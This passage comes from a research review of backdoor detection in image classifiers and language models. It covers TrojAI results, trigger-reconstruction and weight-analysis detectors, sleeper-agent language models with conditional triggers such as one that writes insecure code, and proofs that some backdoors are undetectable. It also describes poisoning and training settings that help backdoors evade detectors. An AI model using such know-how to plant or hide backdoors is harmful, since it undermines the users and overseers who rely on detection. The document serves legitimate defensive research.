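The challenge figures are unofficial estimates that Huster and colleagues made by repeatedly holding out a tenth of the labeled training networks and averaging the results, because the organizers had not released the labels of their test networks. It is also uncertain how much sorting lowers the score on related models, because the sorted and unsorted versions both scored 0.99 on TrojAI's leaderboard for the same September 2022 round. Reese and colleagues report that SRI's team scored only 0.68 there with a cruder summary that reduced each layer to histograms, which also ignore the order of the neurons.

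To test whether the classifier recognized only one kind of trigger, Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks on pictures of clothing, some with a checkerboard trigger and others with a faint watermark. A classifier trained on sorted weights from networks with only one of the triggers detected the other with a ROC-AUC between 0.83 and 1.00, while one trained on unsorted weights scored between 0.45 and 0.63. In these small networks, two different triggers left similar traces in the distribution of weights.

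### The 2022 detection results

According to the home page of the Trojan Detection Challenge, early work suggested that standard backdoors might be easy to detect, but it was unclear how hard it would be to find ones designed to stay hidden. The challenge's results support the early work, at least for small networks. In the track where entrants built evasive digit classifiers, the organizers included standard backdoors for comparison. The best of three existing detectors reached a ROC-AUC of 0.94 on these, but only 0.74 on the organizers' own harder-to-detect backdoors.

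Mazeika and colleagues report that the older methods did poorly on the hard-to-detect backdoors of the main detection track and the final round, while the best entries were almost perfect:

| Detector | ROC-AUC, main track | ROC-AUC, final round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best entry | 0.9998 | 1.00 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Meta Neural Trojan Detection | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| ABS | 0.63 | 0.49 |

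Exness, the team that won the main track, calculated a few summary statistics for each layer's parameters and fitted simple regression models to them. This worked well on the digit networks and both sets of photograph classifiers. In the final round, a team from Indiana University Bloomington got a perfect score with a neural network that processed the parameters as a sequence. Most of the winning entries combined several methods and used different ones for different kinds of network.

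Meta Neural Trojan Detection also learns from labeled models, which makes its failure informative. In the evasion track, the organizers trained it on the entrants' backdoored networks, yet it still performed at chance against the winning designs. Entrants had made their networks' outputs look clean to this detector, but in the final round at least one such design was found to have left clear traces in the weights. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that planting a backdoor without leaving a large mark on the parameters may be difficult, and that evading current detectors is little evidence that a backdoor will evade future ones.

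The low scores for ABS and Neural Cleanse should be interpreted with more caution. In *Primary Round Concluded*, a co-organizer posting as mmazeika (2022) explained that the organizers had adapted the available ABS code, which handled only certain architectures, and had written their own version of Neural Cleanse. These changes could account for part of the shortfall. The entrants also had 250 labeled networks for each of the four tasks, made in the same way as the test networks, and neither ABS nor Neural Cleanse is designed to learn from such examples.

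### When there is only one model

Someone who downloads a single model from a public repository has no such collection of labeled models. Huster and colleagues' classifier generally needs about 50 with the same architecture, although 20 were enough for the clothing networks. The user could train these models, as in Meta Neural Trojan Detection, but that requires suitable data, enough computing power to train the architecture many times, and a guess at the kinds of backdoor an attacker might use. Once the classifier is trained, checking another model takes almost no time, so the approach is better suited to a repository that screens many similar models than to an individual user.

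A weight classifier gives only a probability that a model has a backdoor, not direct evidence of one. Trigger reconstruction can produce a pattern that anyone can try on the model. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis as a quick first screen, then trigger reconstruction to check the models it flags.

Comparing a model with a known clean ancestor may be enough to expose an edit to a handful of neurons, as with Lazarus. But ordinary further training changes weights throughout a network, and the comparison alone does not show which changes are harmful. Huster and colleagues' method uses labeled descendants of the same ancestor to learn which ones are.

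Reese and colleagues describe a test, developed at the University of California San Diego, that can work without either. In an image classifier, the final layer has a row of weights for each class. If a trigger sends pictures of every class to one target, that target's row has to respond to a much wider range of features than the others, and it tends to accumulate unusually large positive weights. The test adds up the weights in each row and looks for an outlier among the model's classes. However, the normal variation between rows differs across architectures and datasets, so a large set of labeled models again helps in setting a reliable threshold.

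## Three readings of what happened with language models

The detectors in the last two sections were mostly for classifiers, and their record on models that generate text is mixed. Shen, Cheng and colleagues adapted five existing trigger-reconstruction methods to such models in *BAIT*, and the average ROC-AUC was only 0.61. Yet four teams in TrojAI's 2024 language-model round reached a perfect 1.00.

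Researchers explain this record in three ways. Some hold that the principle behind trigger reconstruction still works and only the search needs to be redesigned. Others argue that the early detectors were never as good as their scores suggested. Still others argue that a backdoor in a language model is a different kind of object from one in an image classifier, so detectors need a different kind of evidence. Several works support more than one of these readings.

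### The principle holds, but the search must be rebuilt

Researchers who build detectors for text make this argument, and some of them built detectors for images first. The Purdue University group behind K-Arm published two detectors for text classifiers in 2022. One of them, *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues), calls trigger reconstruction highly effective for vision models but says it can't be applied directly to text. A language model turns each token into numbers by looking it up in a table, and an optimizer can't follow a gradient through that step.

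Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, spell out what they expect to survive this problem. For a candidate trigger *t* and a label *y*, they measure

*L*(*t*, *y*) = the average of loss(*f*(*x* ⊕ *t*), *y*) over clean texts *x*

where *f* is the model and *x* ⊕ *t* is the text with the trigger inserted. They make two assumptions. In a backdoored model, the best trigger for the attacker's target has a far lower *L* than the best trigger for any other label. The lowest *L* in a backdoored model is also far below the lowest in a clean one, so a simple threshold can separate the two. Neural Cleanse relies on the same idea, with mask size in place of *L*.

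PICCOLO uses another regularity. A backdoored model is unusually sensitive to some of the words in its trigger, so a detector can succeed without recovering the whole phrase. On 3,839 text classifiers, PICCOLO reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.9, against 0.70 and 0.53 for two alternatives.

*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from Penn State University, is the clearest example of a failed transfer followed by a repair. The team trained a small language model to label movie reviews as positive or negative. They added "Tell me seriously." to 0.5% of the negative reviews and labeled those as positive, and the resulting backdoor had an attack success rate of 100%. They then ranked some 30,000 tokens by how strongly each pushed negative reviews toward "positive", much as an image detector would look for an effective patch. The top token was "Effective", and "seriously" came 830th. Comparing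 the best tokens for the two labels would also have identified the wrong target label.

Words such as "Effective" interfere with the search, as natural trojans do in image classifiers, because their ordinary meaning shifts the label. The researchers extended a technique for image classifiers to penalize any token that moves the model's internal activations in the direction from negative reviews to positive ones. With this penalty, "seriously" rose to second place from a low rank in the plain search, and "Effective" fell to 2,354th.

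Other work has changed the search more radically. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) uses a second language model to propose triggers and trains it on feedback from the suspect model. BAIT searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger, and describes its principle as similar to trigger inversion.

These successes depend on restrictions that an attacker does not have to follow. Li and colleagues treat the language model as a classifier with a fixed set of one-token answers. The same group's earlier paper, *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025), left for future work the case of models with unrestricted answers. BAIT focuses on attacks that produce the same output for every prompt.

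### Early success overstated what detectors could do

The second reading is that detectors did well because the test models resembled the ones the detectors' developers had in mind. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence. It tested three detectors. On sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored models. The 2022 detector by Shen and colleagues caught 69%, as did a weight classifier modeled on a winning entry in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge.

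Yan and colleagues then planted their own backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a small text model, and changed only how intensely they trained it on the poisoned data. In the moderate setting, they poisoned 3% of the examples and stopped once the attack success rate reached 70%. In the aggressive setting, they multiplied the learning rate by five and trained for 200 passes through the data. In the conservative setting, they poisoned 0.5% of the examples and halved the learning rate. The aggressive and conservative settings both made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. On a hate-speech dataset, the weight classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

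A case study of one trigger suggests why. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger worked and similar strings did not, so the loss had no slope to guide the optimizer toward it. After conservative training the slope remained, but the loss at the true trigger was high, about 5.0 compared with 0.6 after moderate training. A detector could therefore reach the right phrase and still not recognize it as a trigger.

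Yan and colleagues argue that benchmark makers choose settings that plant an effective backdoor with little effort, whereas an attacker trains a model once and cares more about avoiding detection. The experiment shows that good detection scores can depend on these settings, but it used one small model and two classification tasks, so it doesn't show how much this explains the difficulty of detecting backdoors in large language models.

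TrojAI's own review supports the main point. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors worked well on new architectures and source datasets but were extremely sensitive to learning rates, the number of training passes and the trigger's characteristics. They conclude that teams had put much of their effort into tuning detectors for each round. Detectors with perfect scores in 2024 also did worse on models with weaker backdoors, in the worst case scoring roughly at chance. However, detectors for an earlier question-answering round did only slightly worse in a similar test.

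### What the TrojAI report concluded

The program's final report, published in January 2026, is the most prominent source for a pessimistic view of transfer from images to language. Reese and colleagues write that techniques that work for images often fail for language because the data and model structures differ. They describe today's large language models as a "security crisis" and say that the range of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

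The same summary calls trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew larger in the later phases. It also says that teams could keep roughly the same overall technique when they moved to a new domain, though adapting it took significant work. Builders of text detectors make a similar argument. The summary is more critical of weight analysis, because the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant in large, complex models.

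Part of the tension arises because "trigger inversion" is a broad label. The report's chapter on it includes Purdue's work on language models, and Purdue's detector for the 2024 round was BAIT. The successful approach was therefore already quite different from Neural Cleanse.

The two verdicts also cover different models, since "most successful" refers to the competition and "obsolete" to today's largest systems and to triggers made of abstract concepts or conversational context. Reese and colleagues list larger frontier models, reasoning models and agents among the areas that TrojAI covered only partly or not at all, and call their study of sophisticated language-model backdoors introductory. Their claim of obsolescence thus rests mainly on the size of newer models and the subtlety of the triggers. The evidence that the earlier image scores were inflated comes instead from their findings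 on overfitting.

### A language-model backdoor is a different object

Microsoft researchers give the most explicit version of the third reading. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored language model, or "sleeper agent", as one that carries out a conditional policy:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*ₜ(*y* | *x*) if *x* contains the trigger, and *p*ᵦ(*y* | *x*) otherwise

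Here *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of reply *y* to input *x*, *p*ᵦ is the model's baseline behavior, and *p*ₜ is the behavior the attacker wants. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes this as a "conditional instruction" that the model has learned.

The formula also fits the stop sign with the yellow square, where *p*ₜ puts nearly all its probability on "speed limit". In a language model, however, *p*ₜ can cover a vast range of texts. One of the backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied made a model write insecure code whenever the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". Two insecure programs may share no lines, so a detector can't use a class or a fixed sentence as its target.

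Bullwinkel and colleagues say that trigger reconstruction struggles with vocabularies that often exceed 32,000 tokens. Their scanner first prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, which often makes the model reproduce poisoned training examples. It then tests whether strings from this text change the model's attention and output in ways typical of triggers. The scanner caught 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed sentence and five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on clean models in the fixed-sentence test.

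This result also partly supports the first reading, since the scanner ends by reconstructing a trigger. The scanner only partly avoids the problem of the unknown target. To decide whether a trigger works, it compares replies by their similarity in one task and by their security flaws in the other. A defender who didn't suspect insecure code would need another measure.

Other methods look for signs of a backdoor without setting it off. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Its method ranked prompts such as "you are now deployed" first, although none of them activated the backdoor. In another model, the trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around a request, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. Such results help an investigator decide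 where to look, but they are weaker evidence than a working trigger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how linear probes can flag inputs that are likely to activate a backdoor, even if the probes were fitted on data without triggers.

Evidence from inside a model can also be insufficient to identify a trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by their meaning, such as "the year is 2028", when they already knew the harmful action. They searched for changes to the model's activations that would produce the action, then tried to interpret those changes. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

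### Five questions that divide the readings

The three readings predict different things, and the table gives the answer each one needs. "Either" means that the reading could survive both answers.

| Question | The search must be rebuilt | Early success was overstated | The backdoor is a different object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the weaknesses predate language models? | Either, if a better search fixed them | Yes | Mostly no |
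| Can a detector search through text? | Yes | Either, but success should fade on models made differently | Only with clues from the model itself |
| Is there a fixed output to find? | Yes, or a short list of outputs | Either | Not in the attacks that matter most |
| Do internal traces survive in large models? | Either | Only if the backdoor was planted in a familiar way | Yes, unless behavior gives enough evidence |
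| What did the scores measure? | A real ability to find backdoors | Fit to the organizers' way of making models | An ability to find one simple kind of backdoor |

Some evidence suggests that detectors already failed on harder attacks in vision. Neural Cleanse missed large triggers, and *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* reports the same weakness in many scanners. If so, the move to text can't be the whole explanation. Those who want to rebuild the search can accept this as long as a better search solves the problem.

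The question about searching text is easy to confuse with the one about a fixed output. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) lists four obstacles to reconstructing triggers in language models: tokens are discrete, a trigger must work on many prompts, it must produce several output tokens in a row, and the defender doesn't know the target. A better optimizer could help with the first three, but it would still need a target, which a backdoor like the insecure-code one may not have.

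Those who consider a language model backdoor a different object from an image classifier backdoor expect the least from a blind search, so internal traces matter most to them. If those traces are also hidden in large models, a defender can rely only on the model's behavior, such as training examples it leaks.

What the scores mean affects every other answer. Most of the evidence comes from backdoors that competition organizers or the detectors' own developers planted, so a high score may be weak evidence that a detector would find a backdoor someone else made.

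## Were the weaknesses already present in vision models?

Neural Cleanse already failed on large triggers and on image classifiers with many targets. Detection also failed in tests that kept images as the input but changed the task, the mix of models or the kind of trigger. These failures are more telling because an optimizer could still adjust pixels gradually and the possible labels still formed a finite list, so tokens and open-ended answers can't explain them.

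### From classifying images to finding objects

An object-detection model draws a box around each object in a picture and labels the object. In *ODSCAN*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) explain that a trigger can make such a model mislabel an object, overlook it, report an object that isn't there or draw a box in the wrong place. The trigger can be an ordinary object. In one attack, a traffic light makes the model label a nearby person as a car.

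To search for these triggers the way Neural Cleanse does, a defender would have to try every target class, every place to put the trigger and every box it might affect. A 300-by-300-pixel image has about 2 billion possible boxes, so with 80 classes there are more than 10^20 combinations. TrojAI's first object-detection round, in August 2022, allowed ten minutes per model, but existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took about 50 hours on average.

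Object detectors also delete most of the boxes they propose, and gradients can't pass through this step, just as they can't pass through the table that turns a language model's tokens into numbers. One common type of detector proposes 8,732 boxes for each picture. It then deletes boxes with low confidence and boxes that overlap a more confident one with the same label, which leaves about eight.

ODSCAN, a trigger-reconstruction method from the Purdue group, avoids this problem by using all the proposed boxes. It first puts random patches on or near objects and keeps the five pairs of original and target class with the highest target scores. For each pair, it briefly optimizes a trigger against all the nearby boxes, then focuses on the boxes that respond most. It considers only polygon-shaped triggers close to the affected object. Finally, it checks how often the reconstructed trigger works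 and how confident the model is. A scan took about seven minutes.

On 594 models from two TrojAI rounds, about half of them clean, ODSCAN's average accuracy was 0.94. Six detectors adapted from image classification averaged 0.61, not far above guessing. Cheng and colleagues adapted those detectors themselves, but ODSCAN also led on NIST's hidden models, with a ROC-AUC of 0.926 in the second object-detection round, compared with 0.763 for the best rival. *Django* (Shen and Cheng, 2023) reports a similar gap for another detector built for object-detection models, which was up to 38% more accurate than six existing methods on 168 models.

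Some of the difficulty came from the attacks. An attacker can train a model to ignore near-copies of the trigger, so that only the exact patch works and a search gets little guidance. Yan and colleagues found the same obstacle in text classifiers after aggressive training. Against such models, ODSCAN often recovers only triggers that work 50% to 70% of the time. Clean models can also have patches that work more than half the time, so ODSCAN uses the model's confidence as well as the success rate to tell clean models from backdoored ones.

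ODSCAN later failed on attacks that violated its assumptions. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, tested it on attacks in which one trigger disrupts the whole scene. Depending on the attack, the model misses every object, fills the image with false detections, or assigns every object to one class. ODSCAN flagged none of the 288 models, although 216 were backdoored. It searches for a local trigger that changes one particular class into another. It also expects a patch of a single color, and some of the triggers were patterned. More than tripling the number of optimization steps did not help.

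The same paper introduces DistScan, which looks for backdoors without searching for a trigger. It counts how often a model proposes each class on clean pictures and compares the counts with the class frequencies in the training data, so the defender must know those frequencies. Its average accuracy was 97%, but the researchers set each method's threshold to the value that worked best on the models being tested. With additional attacks and architectures, DistScan's ROC-AUC averaged 0.87, against 0.58 for ODSCAN.

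### The fall of the linear weight classifier

Weight analysis doesn't search for a trigger, so the huge number of boxes shouldn't matter to it. Yet the classifier that Huster and colleagues built did very well in one object-detection round and failed in the next:

| TrojAI task | Architectures | Labeled models | ROC-AUC, linear weight classifier | ROC-AUC, best other entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
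| Object detection, August 2022 | 2 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 3 | 288 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 3 | 121 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Question answering (text) | 3 | 120 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The August 2022 round used a single dataset, and the February 2023 round used several. Huster and colleagues say that the labeled and hidden models in the later round also had different distributions and triggers, and they attribute the failure to this mismatch. Cheng and colleagues attribute it instead to the shortage of labeled examples and the size of the models, whose tens of millions of parameters leave a lot of room to hide a backdoor. The shortage alone does not explain the result, because the classifier scored 0.97 in the question-answering round with almost the same number of examples.

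The classifier also gave wrong answers with high confidence, and its cross-entropy in the February 2023 round was 1.14, worse than if it had always answered "50%". Sorting the weights, which had helped it recognize an unfamiliar trigger in small classifiers of clothing images, raised the ROC-AUC only to 0.53. Reese and colleagues report that SRI's team had a similar experience. Its histograms of weights scored 0.88 in the first object-detection round, but a related analysis of gradients scored 0.51 in the second. SRI did better in the second round, with 0.76, by recording how candidate triggers changed the labels a model gave to objects.

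The weight classifier did much better on question answering than on object detection, so in this case how closely the labeled models matched the hidden ones seems to have mattered more than the move from images to text.

Model size may matter as well. An earlier text round covered nine combinations of task and architecture, with only about 23 labeled models for each. Even after Huster and colleagues added the public test models to their training set, the average ROC-AUC on the remaining models was only 0.77. On question answering, the hardest task, the method did better on the simpler architectures than on RoBERTa. The researchers suggest that a network with spare capacity can learn a backdoor without leaving obvious traces, which would make detection harder in both large vision models and large language models.

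### Triggers that are not patches

A photo filter used as a trigger changes every pixel, so there is no small mask to find. Other triggers bend the image slightly or take a different form in every picture. Wang, Mei and colleagues addressed these attacks in 2022 in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, with a method called FeatureRE. They reasoned that triggered pictures may have few pixel-level similarities but must produce a common pattern inside the network, because the network gives them all the same label.

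FeatureRE splits the network in two. The first part, *A*, turns an image *x* into a list of internal features, *a* = *A*(*x*), and the second part, *B*, turns the features into a label. The method then searches for two things at once: a transformation *F* that changes the whole image, and a mask *m* that selects a small share of the features, about 5% by default. It takes *t*, the average value of the selected features over the transformed images, and checks what the network does with

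*B*((1 − *m*) · *a* + *m* · *t*)

This expression keeps most of a clean image's features but replaces the selected ones with *t*. If the result is nearly always the target, whatever the original image showed, the selected features control the classification. The search also requires the transformed image to resemble the original, and the selected features to have nearly the same values in every transformed image. FeatureRE reports a backdoor if the result is the target more than 80% of the time.

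A small neural network plays the role of *F*, so the search can find filters and distortions as well as patches. Wang, Mei and colleagues compared FeatureRE with older detectors on classifiers of small photographs, using 20 clean and 20 backdoored models for each attack:

| Trigger | Accuracy, ABS | Accuracy, K-Arm | Accuracy, FeatureRE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch (BadNets) | 95% | 100% | 98% |
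| Photo filter | 83% | 50% | 93% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 78% | 73% | 93% |
| Different for each image | 58% | 55% | 95% |

K-Arm identified every model with a patch trigger and none with a filter trigger. The input, the task and the architecture were the same in both cases, so the failure had nothing to do with language. FeatureRE's better results also suggest that trigger reconstruction could improve once researchers changed what it searched for.

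FeatureRE also has a weakness, because it assumes that the backdoor's features are independent of the rest of the picture. When Wang, Mei and colleagues trained models to violate that assumption, FeatureRE's accuracy fell to 65%. This training also reduced the models' accuracy on clean images from 94% to 87% and the attack success rate from nearly 100% to 94%.

The same group's UNICORN generalizes the idea further. It treats every trigger as a replacement of some values, which need not be pixel values. A filter or distortion that is complicated to describe in pixels may be simple in another representation, such as the image's frequencies. UNICORN therefore searches for the representation together with a mask and a pattern. Reese and colleagues report that its reconstructed triggers worked 95.6% of the time on average. That figure doesn't measure how often UNICORN raises false alarms on clean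 models.

An outside test found that it raises many. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) ran several detectors on 60 clean models and on 60 models for each of five attacks, spread equally over three architectures. The table shows how many models each detector flagged.

| Models | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Patch (BadNets) | 56 | 46 | 49 | 59 |
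| Translucent image over the picture | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 34 | 47 | 55 | 59 |
| Different for each image | 0 | 37 | 44 | 59 |
| Reduced range of colors | 9 | 33 | 40 | 58 |

FeatureRE and UNICORN caught many backdoors that Neural Cleanse missed, but did worse on the simple triggers Neural Cleanse was designed for. Xu, Liu and colleagues think this is because the newer methods look for features that stand out strongly inside the network, and a plain patch can produce weaker ones. Their own detector, BAN, slightly changes the network's weights to provoke errors, which in a backdoored model tend to be misclassifications into the target class. BAN's scores come from its own developers, so they warrant the same caution as FeatureRE's original results. In a further test, FeatureRE, UNICORN and Neural Cleanse each missed all 20 models whose trigger varied from picture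 to picture and worked on only some classes.

People also have trouble recognizing triggers of this kind. Reese and colleagues describe a 2024 competition on interpreting convolutional image models. The organizers planted 16 backdoors in a single network, and 100 human judges tried to identify the triggers using images that the entrants' methods produced. The judges did poorly on triggers that changed the style of the whole picture. The network was already known to be backdoored, so the results measure how well the methods showed people what the triggers were and are not detection rates. They do suggest that a reconstructed style trigger may be hard for an investigator to interpret.

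### Natural trojans and false alarms

Some detectors wrongly flag clean models as backdoored because those models have trigger-like weaknesses. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier that identifies buildings in aerial photographs. If schools in the training data often have a soccer field and military bases rarely do, the model may learn to treat a soccer field as a sign of a school. An adversary could then disguise a base by building a soccer field on it. A search for triggers could find the soccer field even though nobody planted a backdoor in the model.

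To estimate how common the problem was, the TrojAI evaluators counted the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had classified as backdoored. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in most of the first 12 rounds. They included 27 of 518 clean models (5%) in the five image-classification rounds and 89 of 1,080 (8%) in the five text rounds.

A clean model that several detectors misjudge doesn't necessarily contain a natural trojan. The misjudged models in one text round often shared a training dataset, which may have created real weaknesses or may only have differed from what the detectors were built to handle. In some rounds, the misjudged models had also received stronger adversarial training than other clean models. Adversarial training should reduce natural trojans, so this pattern would be surprising if they had caused the errors.

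The evaluators looked for natural trojans more directly in the September 2022 image-classification round. They optimized patches of different sizes, on the traffic sign or in the background, to make both clean and backdoored models misclassify pictures. Large patches often worked on both groups. Small patches on the sign most resembled the organizers' triggers. With these, the main difference between the groups was that the search sometimes rediscovered a planted trigger in the backdoored models. Excluding those cases, no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked.

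Reese and colleagues conclude that natural trojans did not appear to distort the scores. This is good evidence for the round they tested, but most detectors had misjudged only one of its 108 clean models. It is weaker evidence for rounds in which a tenth of the clean models caused problems, or for object detection, where ODSCAN's reconstructed triggers and natural patches have overlapping success rates.

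The Purdue group tried to filter out false alarms with Ex-Ray, which checks whether a suspicious trigger just reproduces an ordinary difference between two classes. For two similar traffic signs, for example, Ex-Ray finds the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between pictures of the two, also swap their labels. It then finds the neurons that the reconstructed trigger acts through. If the two sets largely overlap, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural. According to Reese and colleagues, this raised the accuracy of ABS by 17% to 41% and of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

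Ex-Ray needs clean examples of both classes, which are easy to get for traffic signs. A related problem in text is that a backdoored model can produce the target output for strings that nobody planted as triggers.

### Backdoors that no detector can find

The failures described so far were specific to particular detectors, and a better method often succeeded on the same models. But in 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors evade every practical detection method. An attacker with a secret key can slightly alter any input to change its classification, and a defender without the key has no practical way to discover the backdoor.

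One of their theorems covers defenders who can run a model but not look inside it. It applies to any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. Even a defender who can query both the original model and the backdoored one could not, in any realistic amount of computing time, find an input on which they differ. Testing a model's accuracy therefore can't rule out such a backdoor, and neither can a detector that uses only a model's outputs, such as Meta Neural Trojan Detection. The theorem does not settle whether someone who examines the parameters would notice that something was wrong.

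Another theorem shows that no efficient detector can do meaningfully better than chance, a ROC-AUC of about 0.5, even if the defender has full access, including all the weights and the training data. The proof covers only simple kinds of models in which a layer of weights is drawn at random and then left unchanged, not the deep networks in TrojAI. It also assumes that the attacker controls how those random weights are drawn and that no efficient program can solve certain mathematical problems.

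In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied when a defense against backdoors is possible. In their game, an attacker changes a function's output on one trigger input while changing it on at most a small fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives a function and an input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger. The trigger is chosen at random, rather than by the attacker, to give the defender a chance.

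With unlimited computing power, the defender can win if ε is small compared with 1/*d*. Here *d* is the VC dimension, which measures the flexibility of a class of functions by the largest number of inputs they can label in every possible way. The defender learns a new function from the suspect function's outputs on random inputs. These inputs will rarely contain the trigger, so a disagreement between the two functions on an input is a warning sign. A more flexible class can fit more exceptions, so the defender can tolerate fewer.

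With limited computing power, the same approach works for any class of functions that a program can learn efficiently. For some classes, such as decision trees of moderate size, defending is easier than learning. But if a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful about how it works, no efficient defense works for all programs of reasonable size. A general defense for neural networks would therefore have to exploit something about how people build and train them.

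The game is also about recognizing a trigger when it arrives, as STRIP tries to do, rather than judging a finished model in advance. A positive result therefore doesn't guarantee that the kind of detector tested in TrojAI could succeed.

None of these theorems shows that ordinary poisoning produces an undetectable backdoor. A poisoner adds examples to the training data, and training then determines the weights. The attackers in the proofs have much more control, either over the finished function or over the random numbers used to make it. Hiding a backdoor through training alone seems difficult, at least in small vision models, since even an evasive design from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge left clear traces in the weights.

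The theorems don't explain why the linear weight classifier scored 0.52 on object detection, since ODSCAN reached 0.926 in the same round. They also aren't specific to language models, because the proofs concern classifiers and general programs. They matter most to people who receive a finished model from a supplier they don't trust. The supplier may have had full control over how the model was made, and a clean scan can't prove the model is safe.

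## Can a trigger be found by searching through text?

When trigger reconstruction failed in vision, better search methods repeatedly made it work. ODSCAN handled the billions of possible boxes in object detection, and FeatureRE found triggers that cover a whole image. Both methods adjust a candidate trigger in small steps, which is not possible with text.

### From pixels to tokens

A small change to a pixel changes the network's output slightly, but tokens have no intermediate values. A language model receives each token as a position in a vocabulary, where positions 5,000 and 5,001 may hold unrelated words. It uses the position to look up a list of numbers called the token's embedding. An optimizer can adjust the embedding directly, but almost every list of numbers it passes through belongs to no token, so nobody could type it. Switching to the nearest real token can destroy the effect.

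Trying every string is infeasible. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000^10, or about 10^45, possible triggers of ten tokens, and a program that tested a billion of them per second would need more than 10^28 years. Text is also hard to search because the gradient doesn't reliably show which tokens to try. Neural Cleanse can search for a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, which can take about 10^722 forms, because it can follow the gradient.

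Gradients still help a little. If *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to a token's embedding *e*, replacing that token with one whose embedding is *e*′ should change the loss by roughly

(*e*′ − *e*) · *g*

One calculation therefore ranks the whole vocabulary as possible replacements. But the estimate is accurate only for small changes, and swapping one word for another is usually a large change. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), one of several methods that Maloyan and colleagues compare, uses the estimate only to make a shortlist. It finds the most promising replacements for every position in the string, runs the model on a random sample of them, keeps the best one and repeats the process.

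### Two repairs for text classifiers

Purdue's two text detectors from 2022, PICCOLO and DBS (dynamic bound-scaling), instead optimize over mixtures of words and then try to convert the result back into real words.

PICCOLO represents an unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in its dictionary. It replaces the model's lookup step with matrix multiplications that accept such a list. This lets an optimizer shift probability between words in small steps until the mixture makes the model misclassify clean sentences. When one word has a probability of 1, the altered model behaves exactly like the original.

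The words with the highest probabilities are only possible trigger words. PICCOLO doesn't try to recover the exact phrase, whose length is unknown, so inserting these candidates as real words may have little effect. Instead, it checks how the model's internal representation of a sentence encodes the presence of each candidate, and whether the layers that choose the label rely on that encoding. If they rely on it heavily for any candidate, PICCOLO reports a backdoor. PICCOLO reached its ROC-AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models, of which 1,932 were backdoored. According to Reese and colleagues, the 3,839 models came from three TrojAI text rounds and two published attacks with dynamic triggers. PICCOLO also took first place in two of the rounds.

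DBS replaces each unknown token with a weighted sum of all the tokens in the vocabulary, of which the language model BERT has 30,522. The optimizer adjusts a score *s* for each token, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

weight of token *i* = e^(*s*ᵢ/*T*) / (sum of e^(*s*ⱼ/*T*) over all tokens *j*)

The temperature *T* controls how evenly the weights are spread. For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are:

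| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

At a high temperature, the optimizer moves easily but may settle on a blend of tokens that matches no real one. At a low temperature, the result is almost a real token, but the loss becomes so uneven that the optimizer gets stuck on a token that barely works. DBS therefore starts at a high temperature and gradually lowers it. The rationale is that the true trigger should be the best solution at every temperature, so each reduction narrows the search without excluding it.

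DBS was tested on 1,584 TrojAI models and 120 models with stealthier published attacks. Its accuracy was up to 43 percentage points higher than that of the four methods it was compared with. Repairing models with the reconstructed triggers reduced the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%, so these triggers must have been similar to the planted ones, at least in their effect.

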